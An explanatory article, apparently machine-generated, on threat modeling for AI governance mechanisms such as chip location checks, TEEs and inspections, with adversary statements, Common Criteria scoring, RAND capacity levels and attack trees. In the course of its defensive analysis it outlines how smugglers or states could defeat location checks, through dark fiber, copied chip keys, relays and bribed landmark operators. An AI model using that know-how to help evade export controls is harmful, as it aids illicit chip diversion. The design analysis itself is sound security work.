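# Threat modeling in AI governance proposals: adversary statements, attack trees and security levels

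## What threat modeling is, and who the adversary is in AI governance

Threat modeling is the practice of writing down what a system protects, who might try to defeat it, which attacks its designers have considered and which they have left out. Engineers call the result a threat model. They have written threat models for computer systems for decades, and now write them for cars and buildings too. Threat modeling matters for AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI, because several proposed rules depend on technical checks that someone has a reason to cheat.

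One of these is the location check, which tests roughly where an AI chip is. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, especially to China, but the controls cover the sale and not where a chip goes afterwards. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes authorizing chips cryptographically over 5G, responds to the same gap.

The check works by timing. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that identifies that one chip, and sends the answer back, while the server measures the round-trip time *t*. Light in glass fiber covers about 200,000 km per second, so the chip can be no further away than

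*d* = (200,000 km/s × *t*) / 2.

An answer after 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 km, and an answer after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. These distances assume that the signal travels through fiber at about 200,000 km/s. Radio links are about one and a half times as fast, so a cautious verifier would use 300,000 km/s. Slow routers and winding cables delay the answer, which increases the calculated maximum distance. The check can show that a chip is near a landmark, but a late answer does not prove that it is far away.

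*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. That is coarse for some of the borders that matter, since Gdańsk is only about 100 km from Russian Kaliningrad. The methods are also cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers.

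### Does the location check work?

One adversary is a reseller in Malaysia who buys servers legally and ships them on to China. Erich Grunewald of IAPS describes this route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company or distributor re-exports the chips under new labels, in shipments of anywhere from a handful to 10,000, and then disappears. Such a reseller has money and false paperwork but no chip laboratory. A location check that times chips' replies is useful against this reseller. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a genuine reply from there. If the new owner blocks the replies, their absence is also a warning, provided that somebody keeps a register of which chips should reply.

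A smuggling network may invest far more in deception. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. By Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines during inspections, and one defendant impersonated an assistant from the facility's law firm. Such a network might also lease "dark fiber", i.e. spare optical cable without public traffic. IAPS warns that signals on such a line avoid the usual congestion and detours, so a distant chip can answer as quickly as a nearer one normally would. This would fool a verifier who converts time into distance at ordinary internet speeds. A verifier can prevent this by applying the physical limit above, but must then accept wider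 circles and use more landmarks.

A state laboratory can attack the chip itself. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access can potentially extract the keys that identify chips. With a copied key, the laboratory can put a small computer next to the landmark and let it answer for a chip 2,000 km away. The formula still holds, but the server is timing the small computer's response instead of the chip's. Tee and Happel propose to recognize each chip by its distinctive physical traits instead of a key, and report up to 100% correct re-identification in small-scale tests. These tests are a proof of concept and don't show how well a capable laboratory could imitate a fingerprint.

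So the same check is useful against the reseller, doubtful against the network unless the landmarks are dense, and probably broken against the laboratory. Public debate about the check often doesn't specify the adversary. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements of the Chip Security Act, a pending US bill on tracking chips, potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. In Infobae's account, neither the association nor Foster specifies whom the check has to catch, and both claims could be true if they concern different adversaries.

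### The parts of a threat model

The *asset* is whatever the defender wants to protect. In a location check, the asset is the truth of a report such as "this chip is in Johor", since the defender has already sold the chip itself. The *adversary* is anyone trying to defeat the mechanism. The *attack surface* is every point where the adversary can touch the system. Here, those points are the stored key, the chip's firmware (its low-level software), the network cable, the landmark servers, and the register of chips and owners. A *trust boundary* is where data or commands pass from a part of the system that one party controls to a part that another controls. One such boundary surrounds the circuit that holds the key. If the chip is in a smuggler's data center, the smuggler controls everything there outside that circuit.

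*Assumptions* are the things a design takes for granted. The location check assumes that nobody can copy the key and that the landmarks report true timings. An adversary who controls a landmark can make the timings up. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia's own location feature estimates position from delays to servers that Nvidia runs, so relying on it means trusting Nvidia. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who said in December 2026, after questioning Nvidia's top lawyer, that the company "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. His remark is a reason to write the assumption down so that others can question it, though it is not evidence that the servers report false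 timings.

Anything the threat model leaves out is *out of scope*. The location check cannot locate a chip between export and installation, because a chip in a crate cannot respond to a server. It also cannot identify who is using the chip. Some Chinese firms rent computing power from data centers abroad instead of buying chips, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains, and a location check would correctly show those chips where they should be. A gap of this kind does little harm if the designers state it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for recording the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster, puts preventing undeclared computing resources fully out of scope, so readers know that another measure has to cover it.

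Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modeling in 2014, organizes the work around four questions. The team answers the first, *What are we working on?*, by sketching the chip, the network and the servers and marking the trust boundaries. For *What can go wrong?*, it lists attacks. For *What are we going to do about it?*, it chooses a defense against each attack or decides to accept it. For *Did we do a good job?*, it checks its work, for example by paying outsiders to try to fool the system.

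Many engineers answer the second question with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, as when a computer with a copied key answers for a chip. Tampering is altering data or code, such as the chip's firmware. Repudiation is denying an action afterwards, as when an owner claims never to have received the challenge. Information disclosure is the leak of something confidential, such as the layout of a customer's data center. Denial of service is making the system unavailable, which an owner can do by unplugging a cable. Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that belong to someone else, such as the manufacturer's right to approve firmware. The list helps people notice attacks, but it doesn't show which ones a particular adversary has the resources to carry out. Engineers need other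 tools for that, including attack trees, which break the adversary's goal down into the ways of reaching it.

### The other mechanisms in outline

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's operator. It is usually used with *remote attestation*, in which a chip provides a signed report of the software it loaded. When the software starts, the chip computes a short digest of it and signs the digest with a built-in key. A remote party then checks the signature and compares the digest with the one it expects. IAPS likens this to mobile phones, which send a unique number when they register with a network so that the network can reject phones listed as stolen. The location check is a form of remote attestation that also uses timing.

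TEEs are attractive for AI governance because they could let an AI company prove a fact about its work without showing the work. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the examples of how much computation a training run used and which dataset went into it. However, attestation shows only which program is running, not whether that program does what the regulator wants. TEEs are also vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which someone reads secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use, and they require trust in the manufacturer. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses both enthusiasts who think TEEs solve every problem of trust and sceptics who think their flaws rule them out for an international treaty.

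*Workload classification* means inferring what kind of job a group of chips is doing, such as training a large model or answering customers' queries, from signs like power use, memory traffic or traffic between chips. Usually a *prover*, the party claiming to comply, declares what it ran, and a *verifier* checks the claim. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, the verifier has to establish that the prover could not have tampered with the evidence and that the evidence matches the prover's claims. An adversary might disguise one large training run as many small jobs, or add meaningless traffic to make the workload harder to identify.

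*Inspection* is done by people, who can visit a data center or watch it over video. They can also demand that the owner send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, a variant that Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective. Visits are expensive, and an owner could fake a video inspection with synthetic images. After the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check credentials against names submitted beforehand and to test that the equipment actually runs. Even a thorough inspection can miss activity at another site. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

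Inspection changes what the hardware has to achieve. A *tamper-resistant* chip has to make interference difficult or make it fail for as long as the adversary holds it. A *tamper-evident* chip only has to preserve traces of interference until the next inspection, which CNAS thinks may be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Calling a chip "tamper-proof" means claiming that interference always fails, and an engineer would want to know which adversaries that claim covers.

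### When the owner is the adversary

Most of these tools come from ordinary computer security, where the owner of a device defends it against outsiders. The owner locks the door, installs updates, reads the logs and reports break-ins, because it suffers if the defense fails. In AI governance, the owner is often the party with the motive to cheat. It holds the device, controls its power supply and network connection, and can work on it unobserved for months. It may also have thousands more of the same model to practice on. CNAS warns that companies do not typically design the commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for resistance to well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

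CNAS follows cybersecurity usage and defines an adversary as anyone who tries to circumvent or compromise a mechanism, which can include an otherwise respectable company trying to evade a regulation. A large customer can also come under suspicion. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, smuggled some of them to China, Cyprus Mail reports. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Without having to settle whether Megaspeed is guilty, threat modelers need to determine whether a mechanism would still work if a customer of that size and wealth tried to defeat it.

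Engineers have designed systems before that treat the computer's owner as untrusted. Flashbots, a research organization working on cryptocurrency systems, says TEEs are meant to run software on a remote computer that an untrusted party owns and maintains. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed SGX, its TEE of 2015, for digital rights management on desktop computers, where a film studio wants to keep the viewer from copying the film. But a viewer at home is a much weaker adversary than a state that wants to train AI models.

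Research on locating computers has a similar history. IAPS notes that most delay-based methods come from cloud storage, where the assumed adversary is a provider who breaches its contract by moving customers' data abroad to save money. Such a provider fits the mildest of three classes that IAPS adopts from CNAS. *Minimally adversarial* parties, such as American technology companies, spend little and are very afraid of discovery. *Covertly adversarial* parties, such as international shell companies, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. *Openly adversarial* parties, such as rogue states and their intelligence agencies, spend heavily and do not mind being discovered. Even satellite positioning, which researchers have spoofed with about $200 of equipment, may be enough against the first class, because fear of punishment is the main deterrent. It fails against the other two,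 so a method that passed its tests in cloud storage may have been tested against the wrong adversary.

Who installs and runs a check matters for the same reason. Nvidia's location feature, as TRT World first described it, was optional software that customers install themselves, so a smuggler could leave it off. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, which covers more than 100,000 data center chips, and that it would visit customer sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement makes a missing report a reason to investigate, but it does not stop an owner from tampering with the reports Nvidia receives.

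From an honest owner's point of view, the verifier is also an adversary. A company may worry that a verification chip will leak its trade secrets, and China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors for the United States, which Nvidia denies. A mechanism for use between rival states therefore needs two threat models, and a defense that satisfies one side can alarm the other. For example, if hardware is sealed so that the owner cannot open it, the owner cannot check it either.

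### From threats to mechanisms

In 2024 Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, argued for reasoning from threat models to assurances, and only then to mechanisms. An assurance here is what the verifier needs to be able to rely on. The order matters because someone who starts from a mechanism, such as a location check, will look for problems it solves and tend to picture an adversary it catches.

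When the threat is a reseller diverting chips by the thousand, the assurance might be that officials learn within a month if more than 500 chips from any licensed shipment have left the country. A location check with a register of chips could plausibly provide this, and the loss of a few dozen chips would not matter. When the threat is a state that wants one secret training run on chips it already holds lawfully, the assurance has to cover what the chips compute, and even a perfect location check contributes almost nothing. The designer would look instead to attestation, workload classification and inspection, and would have to ask how much laboratory work by the state each could withstand. RAND's scale of security levels addresses that question.

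## Writing the adversary statement

The adversary statement is the part of the threat model that records whom the mechanism must withstand. A designer has to decide this before choosing a security level. The statement gives the adversary's goal, access, skill, budget, time, knowledge of the design and tolerance for detection. In AI governance it should also give the verifier's possible responses, because they determine what the adversary would lose if detected. The statement can fit on half a page. It is adequate if two engineers who read it separately would agree on whether a given attack is within the adversary's means.

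### What each field decides

The adversary's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Someone who wants to embarrass a chip maker needs to fool the location check only once, and can destroy the chip while extracting its key. A smuggler's customer needs the chip to keep working, which rules out the more destructive methods.

The customer also needs a lot of chips, so the statement should give a number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts adversaries into three tiers, argues that physical attacks do not scale, because probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable actors. That depends on how much it costs to attack each chip. Suppose a laboratory can copy a key for $2,000 once it has worked out the method, and each chip is worth $30,000. Copying 10,000 keys would then cost $20 million, which a buyer might well pay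 to use $300 million worth of chips. At $40,000 per key, copying the keys would cost more than the chips are worth.

The number of adversaries also belongs in this field. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect the learned parameters of AI models from theft, notes that when many groups attempt an attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than any single group's chance. If twenty resellers each had an independent 5% chance of fooling a location check, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

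An adversary's access determines which attacks are possible. A remote attacker can only send data to the chip, the landmark servers or the register of chips. An insider, such as an employee of the manufacturer or the verifier, might change an entry in the register or leak a signing key. An owner with physical possession can measure the chip's power use, open its package or replace its parts. A supplier can alter the chip before the owner receives it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats such supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states, because one backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture reaches every chip in a production run.

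An adversary statement should specify which technical skills the adversary has, since an excellent network engineer may not know how to read a key out of a circuit. It should also cover what the adversary can buy or download. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual that laboratories follow when they test products for security certification, notes that people with little expertise can use attack tools that others have built and freely distributed. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that provides full remote control of a device.

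The budget is what the adversary will spend to defeat the mechanism, not counting the price of the chips. A reseller may handle $60 million worth of servers but be willing to spend only $100,000 on deceiving a location check. For states, the statement should also specify whether the budget includes laboratories and tools they already have. An analyst might estimate that buying or developing a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000, but RAND warns that each further operation costs a state much less because it can reuse the tool.

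Time covers both preparing the attack and how long the deception has to last. A designer can sometimes leave the attacker too little time. Common Criteria describes a secret key that changes every week but takes two weeks to attack. A key fixed permanently in a chip lacks this protection, because the chip's owner can work on it for as long as the chip is useful.

An adversary's knowledge of the design can range from public documents to details that only a few of the manufacturer's employees know. If rival states both have to trust a mechanism, they will probably insist on examining its design. An adversary statement for a treaty should therefore assume that the adversary knows nearly everything except the keys.

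Whether tamper-evident hardware is useful depends on the adversary's tolerance for detection, which in turn depends on how the verifier can respond. Suppose a diversion earns $20 million if nobody notices and nothing if somebody does. A licensed cloud company that would also lose $200 million in future business if caught should not attempt it once the chance of detection exceeds 20/(20 + 200), or about 9%. A shell company with only $1 million to lose would still attempt it until the chance of detection reached about 95%. These thresholds assume that both companies care only about expected profit, but they show why the same inspection schedule can deter one and not the other.

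Some responses also stop the attack itself. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, notes that manufacturers regularly patch connected devices, while smartcards are often hard or impossible to update. A verifier who can require new firmware can fix a software vulnerability on every chip that still connects. But an update can't make a copied key secret again, so the verifier would have to revoke the key or recall the chip.

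### Scoring an attack with Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for security certification. Its evaluators use a point system called *attack potential* to measure how much effort an attack takes. They rate the attack on five factors and add up the points, so a higher total means a harder attack. The values below come from the 2022 edition, for which Common Criteria (2025) published errata.

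| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (attack impossible) |
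| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The window of opportunity combines the length of access with the number of copies the attacker uses up. The window is easy if the attack takes less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies, and difficult if it takes at least a month or at least a hundred copies.

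In one generic attack, someone works out a chip's identity key by measuring its power use. If finding and carrying out the attack takes three months (10 points), an expert (6), documents that the manufacturer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3) and power-analysis tools, which count as specialized equipment (4), the attack scores 23 points before the window of opportunity is counted. For an outsider who needs a month or more with somebody else's chip, the window adds 10 points, for a total of 33, or Beyond High. For the chip's owner, who can work undisturbed and has spare chips, it adds nothing, so the total stays at 23, or High.

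A product certified at the top level has to resist every attack of up to 24 points. If this attack worked, the same chip could keep its top certificate if the evaluators assumed an outside attacker but would fail if they assumed a hostile owner. A governance designer therefore learns little from a certificate without checking what access the evaluators assumed.

The total is also a poor measure of the effort needed to repeat the attack on 10,000 chips. Under Common Criteria, the first success should produce a script for attacking another copy, but the general table gives a single score for the whole effort. Smartcard evaluators score identifying an attack and exploiting it separately. In their scheme, as GlobalPlatform summarizes it, elapsed time earns 1 to 6 points for identification and 3 to 10 for exploitation, so a slow repeat counts for more than slow research. For governance, the exploitation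 score is the better guide to whether someone could fake a whole data center. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, separates access to samples from the window of opportunity. That distinction also suits a large chip owner, who has plenty of samples but perhaps only a few months until the next inspection.

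An adversary statement should give the level of each factor as well as the total score. A layman who needs seven months and a handful of copies scores 20. Experts in several fields who finish in two weeks, with sensitive design documents, specialized tools and unlimited access, score 21. Both attacks rate as High, yet hardly any real adversary would be equally capable of both. The standard allows a security specification to define attackers by their overall potential, such as Moderate, or directly by their expertise and equipment.

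Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. The time scale ends at six months, so a seven-month project and a three-year project both get 19 points. There is no line for money, and none for motivation even though the manual describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. The manual explains that evaluators can rarely derive the probability of an attack from motivation, and that the value of an asset is subjective.

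### Measuring resources with RAND's operational capacities

The figures for money and staff come from RAND's scale of five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which is the attackers' counterpart to its security levels. RAND developed the scale in consultation with experts, 32 of whom it interviewed for the study. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of AI research ideas.

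| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
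| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each level describes an operation, not an organization, so naming "China" or "a nation-state" as the adversary doesn't specify a level. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. Whoever writes an adversary statement therefore has to judge how much of its capacity a state would devote to attacking the particular mechanism.

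The steps between levels are also uneven, with the budget growing tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND calls the levels thresholds along a continuum, so a statement about a $100 million program should give that figure instead of rounding it to OC4 or OC5. Estimates of what the strongest attackers can do are less certain than the figures suggest, because RAND's experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3.

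A bigger difficulty for AI governance is that adversaries may start with more access than RAND's levels assume. RAND was thinking of thieves who have to break into an AI company, and its outside attackers up to OC3 start with no access to the organization. A reseller with $10,000 has an OC2 budget, but it already has the chip on its premises and can try attacks that RAND's OC2 hacker could not. RAND cautions that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their models in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. In treaty verification, chips would routinely be in the suspected state's own territory. A designer who borrows RAND's levels should therefore write the access field separately and expect RAND's estimates of each level's capabilities to be too low.

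### Measuring willingness to be caught with the CNAS settings

CNAS's three settings, from minimally to openly adversarial, include how much an attacker fears discovery, which RAND's definitions leave out. They are vaguer than RAND's definitions about money. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* quotes the full definitions, which range from attackers who "do not spend much on attacks" to those willing to spend "very significant resources", without naming a sum.

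Two companies can have the same resources and need different defenses. Suppose each has ten engineers and $1 million, which makes both OC3 on RAND's scale. One is a cloud provider with a valuable export license, and a tamper-evident seal with an annual inspection may be enough to deter it from cheating. The other plans to dissolve after one delivery, so the prospect of an inspector finding a broken seal next year would not deter it. CNAS's settings distinguish the two companies, which RAND's scale cannot do, but they do not show whether ten engineers could open the seal without leaving a trace. A governance statement therefore needs to describe both the adversary's resources and what it stands to lose if caught.

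When RAND's experts estimated whether attackers at each level could carry out particular attacks, they partly accounted for willingness by considering whether an attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. But they were judging attempts to steal model weights. A company may be bolder or more cautious about misreporting the location of its own chips, so the estimates do not automatically apply to that case.

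In CNAS's settings, spending and indifference to discovery rise together, but real adversaries do not always follow that pattern. A disposable shell company may spend little and hardly care about discovery once its customer has paid. A state that has signed a treaty may spend hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid discovery. The nearest match for that state is "covertly adversarial", although its budget would suit the openly adversarial setting. It is safer to record budget and tolerance for discovery in separate fields and use the CNAS term as a summary.

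### Two statements for the location check

The table describes two adversaries for the same check on chips sold to Malaysia. The figures are illustrative assumptions. A real statement should give evidence for each figure, such as smuggling cases, black-market prices or intelligence assessments. CNAS recommends that the US Department of Commerce work with the intelligence community to analyze specific attackers in different export contexts. That analysis would be one source of evidence.

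| Field | Commercial reseller | State-backed buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and scale | Move 2,000 chips from one licensed shipment to Shenzhen and keep officials from learning of it for more than a month | Run 10,000 chips in China while they all appear to be in Malaysia |
| Access | Possession of the chips until resale; control of the network at the Malaysian site; no contacts at the manufacturer or the landmark operator | Permanent possession; premises next to a landmark server; could recruit an employee of the manufacturer or the landmark operator |
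| Skill | One network technician and a forger of shipping papers | 100 specialists, including chip analysts and intelligence officers |
| Budget for deception | $100,000 | $10 million, not counting existing state laboratories |
| Time | Six weeks to prepare; the deception must last just over a month | One year to prepare; the deception must last two years |
| Knowledge of the design | Public documents and customer manuals | Restricted documents, and sensitive ones if recruitment succeeds |
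| Tolerance for detection | Low until the customer pays, high afterwards | Accepts suspicion but wants to avoid proof, which would end its purchases |
| Verifier's response | Refuse further sales to the company and its known owners; cannot recover the chips | Suspend licenses, demand sample chips for inspection, impose sanctions; cannot enter sites in China |
| Nearest levels | Between OC2 and OC3; covertly adversarial until payment | OC4; covertly adversarial |

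These entries make it easy to judge whether some attacks are feasible. The 23-point attack on the identity key requires an expert, power-analysis tools and three months. The reseller has six weeks and a network technician, so it can't carry out the attack unless somebody sells a ready-made tool for less than $100,000. It can, however, disconnect the chips and blame a faulty router. Following up missing replies quickly therefore matters most against this adversary, because if officials wait 60 days, the reseller will have achieved its goal without any technical attack.

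The state-backed buyer has the staff and the time to copy a key, but it has to copy the keys of 10,000 chips. Its $10 million budget allows at most $1,000 per chip, and to finish within the year it would have to copy about 27 keys a day without damaging the chips. A hardware engineer can try to estimate whether that is possible, which is much easier than deciding whether the check is "secure against China". If the buyer needed only 100 chips, it could spend $100,000 on each, and the engineer might well give a different answer.

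The access field includes recruitment, which suggests a cheaper way: bribing an employee of the landmark operator to falsify the timings. That employee could cover for 10,000 chips almost as easily as for one, so the price of the bribe does not grow with the size of the data center. If the field omitted recruitment, a reader would conclude that the check depends only on how well the chip protects its key.

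The response field also matters. The buyer would only have to fake the signals unless the verifier could demand a random sample of chips at short notice, in which case the buyer would also have to fly them back from China or explain their absence.

### Common errors and their signs

The most common sign of an unfinished adversary statement is an adjective where a number should be. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that "well-resourced adversaries" may physically tamper with chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* refers in similar terms to attackers who may include states. This wording can be adequate in a survey of research problems, but it is not enough for judging feasibility, because a criminal group with $1 million and a state program with $1 billion are both well resourced. A reader who pictures the group will accept a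 mechanism that a reader who pictures the state will reject, and they may never notice that they disagree about the adversary. Giving an OC level, or even a rough budget range, would make that disagreement visible.

Some authors assume the strongest possible adversary by default. One sign of this is that the same all-powerful state defeats every mechanism they consider. There are good reasons for caution. RAND reports that, according to many of its national security experts, the vast majority of the top state operations that they know of never became public, so a list of known attacks underestimates what states can do. Assuming a strong adversary also makes sense when a single failure is irreversible, such as the theft of a model's weights. It makes less sense for a check that is meant to catch bulk smuggling and can tolerate the loss of a few dozen chips. An author who chooses OC5 should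 explain why a state would make defeating the mechanism one of its handful of top-priority operations.

The opposite error is to assume an adversary who lacks exactly the abilities that would defeat the mechanism. For example, a designer who has not shielded the key against physical attack may assume that the adversary works only over the network, even though the adversary owns the chip. The author can check for this error by raising one field at a time. With a budget of $1 million instead of $100,000, the reseller could hire a chip laboratory. If the location check would then fail, the conclusion depends on the $100,000 figure, and the author should show where it came from. Leaving a field blank can hide the same problem, because each reader will assume whatever value suits the argument.

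Designers tend to think of the adversary as the party on the other side, so they can easily forget insiders and suppliers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), which is about secret tampering with AI models, lists insiders alongside nation-states, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The three men in the smuggling indictment described earlier had ties to the server maker.

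The label "OC3" does not fully specify the adversary. RAND puts ten outside professionals and a single senior employee at this level because defending against them takes a comparable investment, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A mechanism could therefore stop the ten professionals and still fail against the employee. The experts these researchers consulted also judged that even OC1 attackers could use several routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

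A designer can find the people missing from an adversary statement by asking who could make each of the threat model's assumptions false. The location check assumes that the landmarks report true timings and that the register matches chips to their owners, so the statement should include the technicians who run the landmarks and the clerk who edits the register. It should also give a price for each of them or explain why the verifier trusts them.

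## Building an attack tree for a governance mechanism

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an adversary could reach its goal. Its root is that goal, taken from the adversary statement. Below the root, the analyst draws the possible attacks, estimates the resources each would require, and compares those estimates with the resources in the statement. The diagram shows together attacks that different specialists would otherwise study separately. For example, a chip engineer may spend months estimating how hard it is to copy a key without knowing that a broker sells similar chips that have no key.

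### Schneier's safe

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) illustrates the method with a safe. The root is "open the safe", and below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. "Learn the combination" divides into finding it written down or getting it from the owner. The analyst keeps dividing until somebody can estimate the difficulty of each final step, called a leaf.

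Branches join at either an OR node, where the adversary needs only one of them, or an AND node, where the adversary needs all of them. The four ways of opening the safe join at an OR node. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because the thief has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

Schneier marked each leaf as possible or impossible and worked upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one of its branches is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In his example, the two possible attacks were cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

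Schneier had applied for a patent on the method in December 1996, and Jonathan Weiss of Bell Laboratories had drawn very similar "threat trees" before that. In a survey of twenty years of research, Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) trace the calculation further back, to fault trees, which engineers use to work out how failures of single parts combine into an accident. Unlike a failing part, an adversary looks for the cheapest way in.

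### Passing values up the tree

The leaves can carry other values besides "possible" and "impossible", and each kind of value has its own rule for OR and AND nodes.

| Value | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The cheapest branch | The sum of the branches |
| Minimum skill | The least demanding branch | The most demanding branch |
| Special equipment | Necessary only if every branch requires it | Necessary if any branch requires it |
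| Time | The fastest branch | The sum if steps follow one another, the longest if they run in parallel |
| Probability of success | The likeliest branch, if the adversary has one attempt | The product, if the steps are independent |

It is easy to overlook that the probabilities of an attack's steps can be multiplied only if the steps are independent. Suppose an attack requires two steps and each succeeds half the time. If they are independent, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. If both depend on the same corrupt employee, they may succeed or fail together, which brings the probability closer to 50%. If success at one step sets off an alarm that ruins the other, the probability is close to zero. An analyst who doesn't know how the steps are related can say only that the probability is between 0 and 50%. Attacks on governance mechanisms have many related steps, because one insider or one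 leaked document can help with several of them.

Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out when these calculations are valid. They define a tree's meaning as the set of complete attacks it contains, where each attack is a collection of steps. Their example is a tree for getting a free lunch, which comes down to six attacks, such as ordering a meal and leaving through the bathroom window. Two analysts can draw the same six attacks as differently shaped trees, and a calculation should give both analysts the same answer. Mauw and Oostdijk show that it does if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. For costs this means that

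*x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*).

Here the adversary must take step *x* and can then finish with either *y* or *z*. Adding the cost of *x* to that of the cheaper finish gives the same result as calculating the cost of both complete attacks and taking the lower total.

Mauw and Oostdijk show that the defender's cost of blocking every attack fails this test, even though the rule for calculating it seems sensible. The rule adds costs at an OR node, because the defender has to block every alternative, and takes the lowest cost at an AND node, because blocking one necessary step is enough. Suppose a smuggler needs forged papers and one of two shipping routes. Stopping the forgery would cost $3 million, and closing each route would cost $2 million. By this rule, the defense costs $3 million, because stopping the forgery is cheaper than closing both routes. But if a second analyst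 draws the same situation as two complete attacks, one for each route, the cheapest block for each attack is $2 million and the total is $4 million. An analyst can therefore calculate the adversary's costs node by node but should compare the defender's options as complete sets of measures.

### A tree for the location check

The tree below concerns the location check, and all its figures are invented. The adversary wants an organization in a prohibited country to use *n* advanced chips without any report reaching the authorities. The costs are what the adversary pays beyond the normal price of the chips or computing time.

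- **Goal: use *n* chips from a prohibited country, unreported (OR)**
  - Buy chips that lack the check: $5,000 per chip
  - Defeat the check (AND)
    - Develop a method: $20 million, once
    - Apply it: $2,000 per chip
  - Rent equivalent computing power abroad: $6,000 per chip

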